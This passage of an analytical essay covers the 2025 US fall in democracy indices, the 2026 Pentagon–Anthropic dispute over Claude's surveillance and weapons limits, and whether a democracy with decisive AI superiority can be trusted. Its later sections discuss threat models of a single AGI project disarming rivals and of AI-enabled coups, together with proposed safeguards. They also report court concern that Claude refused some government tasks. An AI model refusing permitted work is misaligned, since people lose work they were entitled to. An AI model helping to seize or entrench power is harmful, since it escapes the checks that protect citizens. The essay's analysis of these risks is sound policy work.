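| South Korea | 0.74 | 22 | 0.82 | 0.91 | Clear rise |
| Canada | 0.74 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.87 | No clear change |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.90 | No clear change |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.90 | No clear change |
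| Israel | 0.59 | 48 | 0.69 | 0.85 | No clear change |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Clear fall |
| India | 0.26 | 105 | 0.38 | 0.58 | Clear fall |

These scores come from Nord and colleagues. V-Dem recalculates its whole history every year, so stringing together the scores from older reports would give a misleading series. The last column uses V-Dem's own comparison of 2015 with 2025 and counts only changes that are large and statistically significant. (Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are at least as important to the supply of chips, scored 0.70 and 0.77.)

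Comparing two years can miss changes between them. South Korea was on V-Dem's list of declining countries only a year earlier, and its score recovered after martial law failed. Israel lost V-Dem's "liberal democracy" label in 2023, when its government was trying to weaken the Supreme Court. Britain has just joined the list of declining countries, even though its LDI has not clearly changed since 2015. The list depends only on the electoral index.

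### What fell in the United States

The American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term, then recovered about half of that loss to reach 0.79 by 2023. It slipped to 0.75 in 2024, about level with where Canada and Japan are now. In 2025 it fell to 0.57, which places the United States closest to Slovakia and Greece in the ranking.

The one-year fall of 0.18 was about three times as large as the next largest in the world. V-Dem finds that only 36 of its 25,464 yearly scores going back to 1789 show a bigger drop. The biggest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

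Nord and colleagues call the speed of the American decline "unprecedented in modern history". Given those 36 larger drops, the claim is too strong for all countries, but it fits the elected leaders in their comparison. The American score has fallen by 0.22 since 2023. A fall of that size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under Narendra Modi in India and Erdoğan in Turkey.

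| Part of the index | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression and the media | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Right to vote, and rule by elected officials | No change | No change |
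| Clean elections | Rated for 2024 | Almost entirely carried over |

Legislative limits on the executive are at their lowest level in more than a century. The experts' rating of Congress for investigating wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Their rating for oversight by other bodies, such as auditors and prosecutors, fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

Some of the evidence behind these ratings is easy to count. Trump dismissed inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse, from at least 17 agencies. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, compared with 55 in the first year of his first term. Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, and did little to stop the administration from cancelling or redirecting money it had approved.

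The courts resisted Trump more than Congress did. Four federal judges ruled against executive orders that punished law firms for representing his opponents. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down some of his tariffs, but he then imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. This may help explain why the score for judicial limits fell, but by much less than the score for Congress.

By V-Dem's formula, weaker checks on the president explain only about half of the decline in the LDI. The scores for 2024 imply a liberal component of about 0.89. If only that component had fallen, to 0.75, the LDI would have been about 0.66. If only the electoral index had fallen, the LDI would have been about 0.65. The electoral index mattered this much, even though V-Dem rated no new elections, because it includes freedom of expression. Trump sued newspapers over their reporting, the White House took control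 of which reporters could cover him closely, and the administration used federal funding to pressure universities.

### What other indices found

Freedom House scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. Pew Research Center notes that the United States always scored at least 90 until 2015 and has scored below 90 since. It scored 81 for 2025, three points lower than the year before, but Freedom House still calls it "free". Its score fell more between 2005 and 2025 than that of any other free country except Nauru and Bulgaria.

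The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, rates countries' democracy from 0 to 10 and has classed the United States as a "flawed democracy" since 2016. Democracy Without Borders reports that the American score fell by 0.2 to 7.65 in 2025 and the country dropped six places to 34th, while the EIU found that the global average had stabilised.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks hundreds of academics to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. By September the group thought the ratings were closer to those of a "mixed or illiberal democracy" than a full democracy, according to Wikipedia's *Democratic backsliding in the United States*.

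| Index | Before | After | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, LDI | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |
| Bright Line Watch | 67 (November 2024) | 55 (February 2025) | 12% |
| V-Dem, electoral index | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 (2025) | 10% |
| Freedom House | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| EIU | 7.85 (2024) | 7.65 (2025) | 2% |

All the scores fell, but by very different amounts. The last column is only a rough comparison, because ten points on one scale need not mean the same as ten on another. The indices also measure different things. The EIU index includes political participation, which may stay steady or rise when people are angry with their government. For example, about seven million Americans attended protests against Trump on October 18, 2025.

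The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, started its own index, with results closer to V-Dem's. Its *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) gave the country 57 out of 100. The score for the executive fell from 9 out of 10 to 3 because the administration had reduced or dismantled agencies without authority from Congress. *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* stresses that elections were still free and that they offered a way to reverse the decline.

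The larger falls in the table come from surveys of outside experts, many of them academics. Freedom House and the EIU, which rely more on their own analysts, found much smaller falls. The outside experts either noticed something the analysts were slow to record or overreacted.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this problem before Trump returned to office. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they collected indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, how close those elections are and whether leaders evade term limits. Overall, these indicators showed little evidence that the world had become less democratic in the previous decade, although expert ratings had been falling. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they kept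 reading about backsliding, and started giving lower marks for the same behaviour. Such a change would be hard to detect with V-Dem's model, because everyone's thresholds would have moved together.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that choosing objective indicators requires judgement too. They argued that such indicators miss much of what modern leaders do to weaken democracy, since a government can frighten journalists and fill the courts with allies while still holding close elections. They also looked for evidence that their experts had become harsher over time and found little.

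Any bias in the American score for 2025 would have to be specific to the United States, because growing pessimism about the whole world can't explain that score. The average LDI across all countries barely moved, from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

V-Dem doesn't name the people who rated the United States, but many are presumably academics, and few American academics support Trump. His administration was also cutting their universities' research funding. Some may have marked the country down out of anger, though people whose institutions were under pressure also had good information about that pressure.

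The decline is very probably real, because the dismissals, cancelled spending and executive orders happened whatever the experts think of Trump. Its size is less certain. A true fall of 0.10 or 0.12 would still be exceptional for a rich democracy, and would be somewhat closer to what the other indices show than V-Dem's figure is.

V-Dem's researchers also disagree among themselves. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to its "inflated language" and think it overstates the recent global decline. They would prefer to count every country equally. The report often weights countries by population, so India and the United States dominate the results. But the four stand by the data and call the American fall the "big story" of the year.

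### The midterm elections of November 2026

V-Dem rates election fraud, voter intimidation and similar features only in years with a national election. Its 2025 score for the United States therefore relies on the 2024 elections, which its experts considered free and fair. The index could not reflect anything the government did in 2025 to influence the next election.

Federal actions gave reason to worry about that election. The Justice Department demanded voter records from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. In March 2025 Trump signed an order requiring people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote, though courts blocked many of its provisions. The FBI searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, which had been at the centre of Trump's false claims about the 2020 result.

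Republicans in Congress also promoted the SAVE Act, a bill to require documents such as a passport or birth certificate for voter registration. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) cites estimates that 52% of registered voters had no valid passport in their current legal name and that 11% had no access to their birth certificate. It describes the bill as a last-ditch attempt to keep Congress in Republican hands.

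Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton who studies Congress, predicted that the 2026 election would be normal, and the result supports her. On November 3 the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, and Trump said he would accept the outcome. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War.

An election that the governing party loses is better evidence than an expert's rating, because it shows that the government either didn't try to control the result or couldn't. Some eligible citizens may still have found it hard to vote, and the Republicans might have lost by more under different rules. Trump's own office also wasn't at stake, unlike in 2020, when he tried to overturn his defeat.

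V-Dem's next release, due in March 2027 (Our World in Data, *Liberal democracy index*, 2026), will include ratings of the midterms. Good ratings would probably not raise the American LDI score much, because the ratings for 2024 were already high. Staffan Lindberg, who founded the V-Dem Institute, warned before the vote that bad ratings would lower the score further (V-Dem). If they lowered the electoral index from 0.74 to 0.69 and nothing else changed, the LDI score would fall from 0.57 to about 0.53.

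V-Dem's 2027 release will be of little use for judging how well the new Congress checks the president, because its scores describe each country on December 31, 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. If Democratic-led committees start holding hearings and demanding documents, the effect will first appear in the scores published in 2028.

Opposition control of Congress may not be enough to restore the score. Democrats also took control of the House in January 2019, but *Visualizing the erosion of American democracy* notes that the American score fell in each year of Trump's first term, including 2019 and 2020. This time they have the Senate too, which lets them reject his nominees. Nord and colleagues find that about 70% of recent declines worldwide eventually reversed, often around the first election after they began, though many of those countries had already stopped being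 democracies by then.

### Where a winner would start from

AI superiority did not cause the American decline, because no country had it. The American score also fell during the first Trump term, which ended before ChatGPT was released.

A powerful rival did not prevent the decline either. American institutions held up worse in 2025, when politicians in both parties regarded China as a serious threat, than in the 1990s. We would expect the opposite if fear of an enemy protected democracy. South Korea, Japan, India and Israel all have hostile or threatening neighbours, but their scores range from 0.26 to 0.74 with no obvious pattern. The American decline might have been larger without China, though the scores provide no evidence of this.

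The order of events is closer to what the theory of gradual concentration predicts. Limits on the executive and press freedom weakened while elections remained competitive. V-Dem's 2025 data alone can't establish this, because the election ratings had almost no chance to fall, but the midterms make the evidence for it much more convincing.

The case for a democratic lead depends on voters, courts, legislatures and journalists restraining the winner. By V-Dem's ratings, Congress and the press became much weaker in 2025 and the courts slightly weaker. If the United States won decisive AI superiority in the next few years, it might do so with weaker checks on its government than it had in 2016, even if winning did not weaken them further.

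This weakness is particularly bad in Congress, which would have to decide how much of the income from AI to tax, whether government systems must refuse unlawful orders, and who may inspect those systems. Voters showed in 2026 that they could still replace members of Congress, but they can do so only every two years, and an administration could buy and deploy a great deal of AI between elections.

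## The Pentagon, Anthropic and AI surveillance of Americans in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. Congress had set no specific limit on AI surveillance, so Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up arguing about one in contract negotiations.

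### What AI adds to surveillance

American agencies can learn a lot about citizens without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But apps and advertisers collect similar data, and agencies have bought it from brokers. A report for the director of national intelligence, released in 2023, warned that data on sale covers nearly everyone and can reveal things agencies could once learn only by targeting a particular person.

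Buying data costs much less than paying people to go through it. Suppose a government had everything that 250 million adults wrote in a day, at 1,000 words each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need about 2.1 million readers. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $200 billion a year. A language model would process the same text as about 330 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, this would cost about $120 million a year, roughly 1/1,700 of the cost of the readers.

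The example leaves out the cost of collecting the text, most of which an American agency could not lawfully collect. It also leaves out the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one adult in 1,000, 250,000 people would come under suspicion, and checking them would take a lot of staff unless the government let software do that too. Even so, the main practical obstacle to watching everybody used to be the number of people needed to do it, some of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist.

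### Tax records and face scans

Since 2025 the government has combined records that agencies used to keep apart. In March of that year President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another, citing waste and fraud. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the acting head of the IRS resigned. ICE later asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000 of them, and in November a federal judge blocked further sharing.

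ICE officers have also used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs people's faces and compares them with pictures in government databases. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

Neither example involves a language model reading Americans' messages, and there is little public evidence that any agency has tried that on a large scale. The tax case mainly concerned immigrants. But people had given the IRS their addresses to pay tax, and the app lets an officer identify a stranger in seconds.

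### How the negotiations failed

The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it had to rely on the contract to enforce these bans.

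That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put similar wording in every contract for AI services.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

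Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

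On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. He justified this with a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called the company hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

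| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
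| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and struck them down in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and should have given the company a chance to respond first. The Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years while granting Anthropic security clearance and praising its work. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly tamper with Claude once the military was using it, which left little to justify the measures except a general lack of trust. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose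 another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld it in September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it. The majority wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

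The majority had some evidence that refusals could cause trouble. According to the opinion, Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026)). In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas worried that models "shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

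This is a very broad reading of the law, since every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor that wouldn't send employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with the California result, because the laws differ. That difference explains why the two courts could disagree about what counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. On the wider ban, which Hegseth announced in a post attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", the evidence supports Lin's view of the motive. It is easier to believe that the contract dispute alone would have led the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems, and the Washington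 ruling covers only those systems and contractors' work for the department.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed about the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought it did not cover Anthropic. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, with Trump appointing Katsas and Rao, so the panel did not split by party. Joe Biden appointed Lin.

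On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18 the administration urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

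### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters cannot remove Dario Amodei as they can a president, so company executives like him have no democratic mandate to forbid a military use of AI that Congress and the courts allow. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which no commander would want to do during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses once the armed forces depend on its product. The Pentagon also said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

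This is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weak reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" may protect people much less than it seems to. The company told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of domestic surveillance that current laws were not designed to cover. An agency that had lawfully bought location and browsing records might use a model to list everybody who attended a protest, work out who organised it and summarise their private lives. Congress has never voted on whether an agency may do this. The executive branch's own lawyers would usually decide first whether it was lawful, perhaps in secret. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records for years under an interpretation of the law that an appeals court later rejected.

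Anthropic's exclusion is a weak substitute for a law. It applies only to Anthropic's products, and the company could drop it in the next negotiation, as it dropped most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but makes a similar objection. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) says Congress has "abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy and left Americans reliant on "the whims of private companies". In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

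EFF is right that this is the bigger problem. The Pentagon's case for obeying elected officials is strongest where those officials have made a decision, and Congress has mostly avoided making one on AI surveillance. EFF also notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that refused the same contract without giving interviews or publishing statements might therefore have less protection than Anthropic did.

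### What one refusal was worth

The courts moved quickly for a national security case. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, while the Supreme Court took more than six years to give prisoners at Guantánamo a constitutional right to a hearing. Her order mattered to Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. But neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to watch Americans, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave that question open.

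The refusal itself did little to limit the Pentagon, because Anthropic was easy to replace. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. When a president attempts a self-coup, he may need several commanders at once, and one who refuses can stop him. A department buying AI needs only one willing seller. If four companies could do the job, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is

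$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

so the department would still find a supplier about 59% of the time. Buying from several suppliers may guard against a self-coup, but it also makes it easier to get around a company that says no.

In early March, OpenAI said it had added wording to its Pentagon contract that barred the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. If that wording is enforceable, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Amodei doubted that the wording was much of a safeguard. In a leaked internal memo, he called an earlier set of protections in the deal "safety theater".

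The punishment may still discourage other companies from refusing. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in October, warning that the ruling would let this and later administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Several of them had served under Democratic presidents, but an administration of either party could use the power they describe.

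Apart from the courts, Anthropic's main protection was probably the quality of its models, because a government that wants the best model has some reason to compromise with its maker. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos.

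In a country with decisive AI superiority, one or two companies might be far ahead of the rest. If one of them refused a government demand, the government would find it harder to use another supplier and would have a stronger motive to compel the company. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic even though he could choose among several other suppliers.

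## Whether regime type is a sound basis for trust

An elected government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work, and a judge in the same democracy struck down the broadest of its measures. We therefore can't predict much about how a government would use a decisive lead in AI just from knowing that its country is a democracy. Trusting such a country could mean trusting that it is a democracy now, that it will stay one in ordinary times, or that it will stay one after gaining a decisive lead. The case for a democratic lead depends on all three, and there is far less evidence for the third than for the other two.

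### What a clean record can show

Elections and expert ratings are good evidence of how democratic a country is now. The survival of nearly every rich, old democracy is good evidence that such countries will stay democratic under conditions like those of the past 75 years. But throughout those years, leaders who broke the rules faced possible resistance from voters, strikers, reluctant officers and often foreign governments. The record therefore doesn't show whether leaders followed the rules out of principle or out of fear of the consequences, and the only way to find out would be to give up the power to impose those consequences.

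Suppose a share $q$ of democratic governments would keep the rules even if nobody could punish them, and the rest keep the rules only because somebody can. If a clean record has probability $a$ for the principled kind and $b$ for the other, the chance that a government with a clean record is principled is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

Suppose half of governments keep the rules on principle and the other half out of fear. If fear is as reliable as principle, so that $a$ equals $b$, the probability that a government with a clean record is principled stays at 50%, however long the record is. If principled governments keep the rules in 99.9% of years and fearful ones in 99.5%, a century without a violation raises that probability only to 60%.

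Better evidence comes from times when a government could have broken a limit on its power with few consequences and didn't. Parliament gave younger women the vote in 1928 though little forced it to, and Truman gave back the steel mills although the Supreme Court had no means of making him. But neither government could have lasted long without its people's work and taxes. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AGI and world government* by MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) similarly argues that people have tried democracy, but never when elected leaders had a chance to seize so much power so quickly.

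### Promises made before the victory

A government racing for the lead has good reasons to promise restraint. Other countries supply machines and materials it needs, and some might attack rather than fall hopelessly behind. Once it has won, it has a reason to break the promise, and other countries can do little if it does. Because everyone can see this in advance, the government has a commitment problem.

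North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe the problem using loans to a king. A king who repays can borrow again, so he may keep his word without anyone forcing him. In the standard formula from game theory, he repays when

$$G < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}v$$

where $G$ is what he would save by defaulting, $v$ is what being able to borrow is worth to him each year, and $\delta$ is how much he values next year compared with this one. In an illustrative example, defaulting would save him £110,000.

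| Situation | $\delta$ | $v$ (£000) | Value of future loans (£000) | King's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, with one group of lenders | 0.95 | 10 | 190 | Repay |
| A war that could cost him his throne | 0.80 | 10 | 40 | Default |
| Other lenders appear | 0.95 | 4 | 76 | Default |
| Secure, with little need to borrow | 0.99 | 1 | 99 | Default |

According to North and Weingast, medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but several defaulted when they found a second, usually larger source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars. Rulers also defaulted under the strain of major wars.

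A government with decisive AI superiority would be closest to the last row. It could be patient, which helps, but other people's cooperation might be worth so little to it that patience wouldn't be enough.

Constitutional law is the usual answer to this problem, but Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people obey it. Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler who can repeal laws can free himself from any that trouble him. Pointing to the courts doesn't answer the question, because it leaves unexplained why a president with an army listens to judges. James Madison expected that if a rebellion frightened people into wanting to suspend habeas corpus, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". His remedy was to give power to people whose interests would lead them to defend constitutional limits. Levinson points out that this works only if the arrangement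 giving them power is stable, and that Madison never explained why it would be.

The law professor Josh Chafetz replies that people may also keep to a constitution because they feel morally obliged to. That feeling needn't disappear after a victory, so it might be the constitution's most durable support, though it would matter less in a government that had replaced most of its staff with machines.

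### How Parliament bound the king after 1688

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, used threats to get loans and rarely repaid them on time. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, which was still outstanding a decade later. Judges who ruled against the Crown lost their posts. In 1624 Parliament restricted the sale of monopolies, but the Crown could evade the law as long as it didn't depend on Parliament for money. In the 1630s higher customs duties almost let Charles I manage without Parliament.

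Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, but the monarchy returned in 1660 and his sons repeated some of his methods. The Crown rewrote the charters of many boroughs to shut out its opponents, the Whigs. In the mid-1680s, those boroughs sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of them a Whig. When James II then turned on his own supporters as well, they joined the opposition, and William of Orange and his wife Mary replaced him in the revolution of 1688.

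Under the settlement that followed, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could check how the government spent the money. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will or enforce his own proclamations through special courts. North and Weingast think this bargain was self-enforcing for two reasons. Parliament's side had removed two kings in 40 years, so the next king had reason to be careful. In return for sharing power, William also got enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Lenders evidently believed the new promises, since government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

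Parliament might have used its new power as badly as the king had used his. North and Weingast argue that one reason it didn't is that the Crown, Parliament and the courts could obstruct one another. In 1641 Parliament had also destroyed the central machinery for overriding people's rights, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it.

Limits on a government may depend on a strong party that wants to keep them, as well as on institutions. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto makes a government's promises more believable only when party interests are arranged in the right way. His later book suggests that the growth of the Whig Party did as much for British credit as the constitutional changes did.

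Both explanations depend on the king still needing other people. William needed taxes every year and loans to fight a powerful rival, and he couldn't lawfully keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Even his predecessor's removal had relied on the Dutch army William brought with him. A government with decisive AI superiority might have its own income and automated forces, and no foreign army could remove its leader. It would probably also have the machinery of control that England had dismantled.

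### Trusting democracy, safeguards or nobody

Some people accept that democracy is an imperfect guide to whether a country can be trusted but think there is no better one. MacAskill and Hadshar call democracy the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AI coalition.

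In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) describes winning a major war as a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states, withdraw, or accept limits on itself to build a lasting order. He argues that democracies can commit to such limits more convincingly than other states can. He thinks this helps explain why America's allies stayed close to it even after the Soviet collapse left it far stronger than any of them.

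But the United States wanted those allies for its contest with the Soviet Union, and its superiority was never decisive. Accepting limits also makes most sense for a country that expects its lead to shrink. And an alliance that restrains a country abroad may do nothing to make its president obey the legislature at home. Whether a government is democratic is probably still the most useful single fact to know about it, but it is a weak guarantee of how a particular winner will behave.

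Others would base trust on specific safeguards rather than on regime type. Democracies can differ enormously in how well their legislatures investigate the executive, and a single democracy can change substantially in a year, as the United States did in 2025. Checking the safeguards gives a better idea of what might go wrong, but it doesn't explain why a powerful leader would leave them in place. Levinson's partial answer is that the basic structure of government may be harder to overturn than any particular policy. If he is right, a court's power to block an order should last longer than a rule about what AI may do.

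Preventing any single state from winning might also avoid the need to rely on a winner's promises. Amodei gives one reason this might not be enough. Even if several powers held one another in check, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI. Any state or group strong enough to stop the leading state might also need watching.

MacAskill and Hadshar also think a single winner could emerge very suddenly. The first project to build AGI, which they define as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, would decide whom its systems obeyed. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project might be able to disarm every other power and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if no one had planned it.

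I think avoiding a single winner matters most, because a state that others can still resist has a reason to keep its promises.

 But that offers no protection if a winner emerges anyway, so it still matters which safeguards would hold.

### Which safeguards would outlast the victory

A safeguard is useful here only if it would still work against a victorious government that wanted to remove it. Amodei's limits would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. Yet the American government could probably record everything people say in public without violating the Constitution, and AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. Amodei would support new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent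 this.

A majority could repeal an ordinary law. Repealing a constitutional amendment would be much harder because it takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But even an amendment would work only if officials or machines obeyed it. Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, but nobody could enforce it against a country with decisive superiority.

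His limits also restrict what a government does with AI more than what it owns. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that he considers the tools he would restrict at home legitimate against foreign autocracies. A winner would therefore already have a surveillance system built for use abroad, and would only need to turn it on its own citizens. His rule also judges a democracy by comparison with its autocratic adversaries, so it would lose its standard if none were left.

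Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight from outside the executive. Forethought, in its work on AI-enabled coups, proposes that orders to military AI should need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. If the weapons physically wouldn't work without a judge's approval, the veto could survive a victory better than a committee that only receives reports, though the executive might still build a second force without that requirement. Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, which is useful only if those bodies can act on the alert.

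Forethought argues that a powerful leader could not remove all such safeguards alone, and that leaders may think about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards before they know who will benefit from a coup. This is a good argument for acting early, while each party still expects to spend time in opposition.

Buying AI from several suppliers lets one company's systems monitor another's. But this requires the suppliers to have similar abilities, and Forethought warns that it wouldn't work if a single project had a large lead. After a victory, the suppliers might also all need one government's permission to operate. This safeguard would probably survive only if the country had won without merging its AI companies into a national project.

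Sharing control with allies would leave part of the system outside the winner's territory. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that the United States and eight allies found a joint project and ban large training runs outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks AI improving its own software may have a smaller effect than he previously thought.

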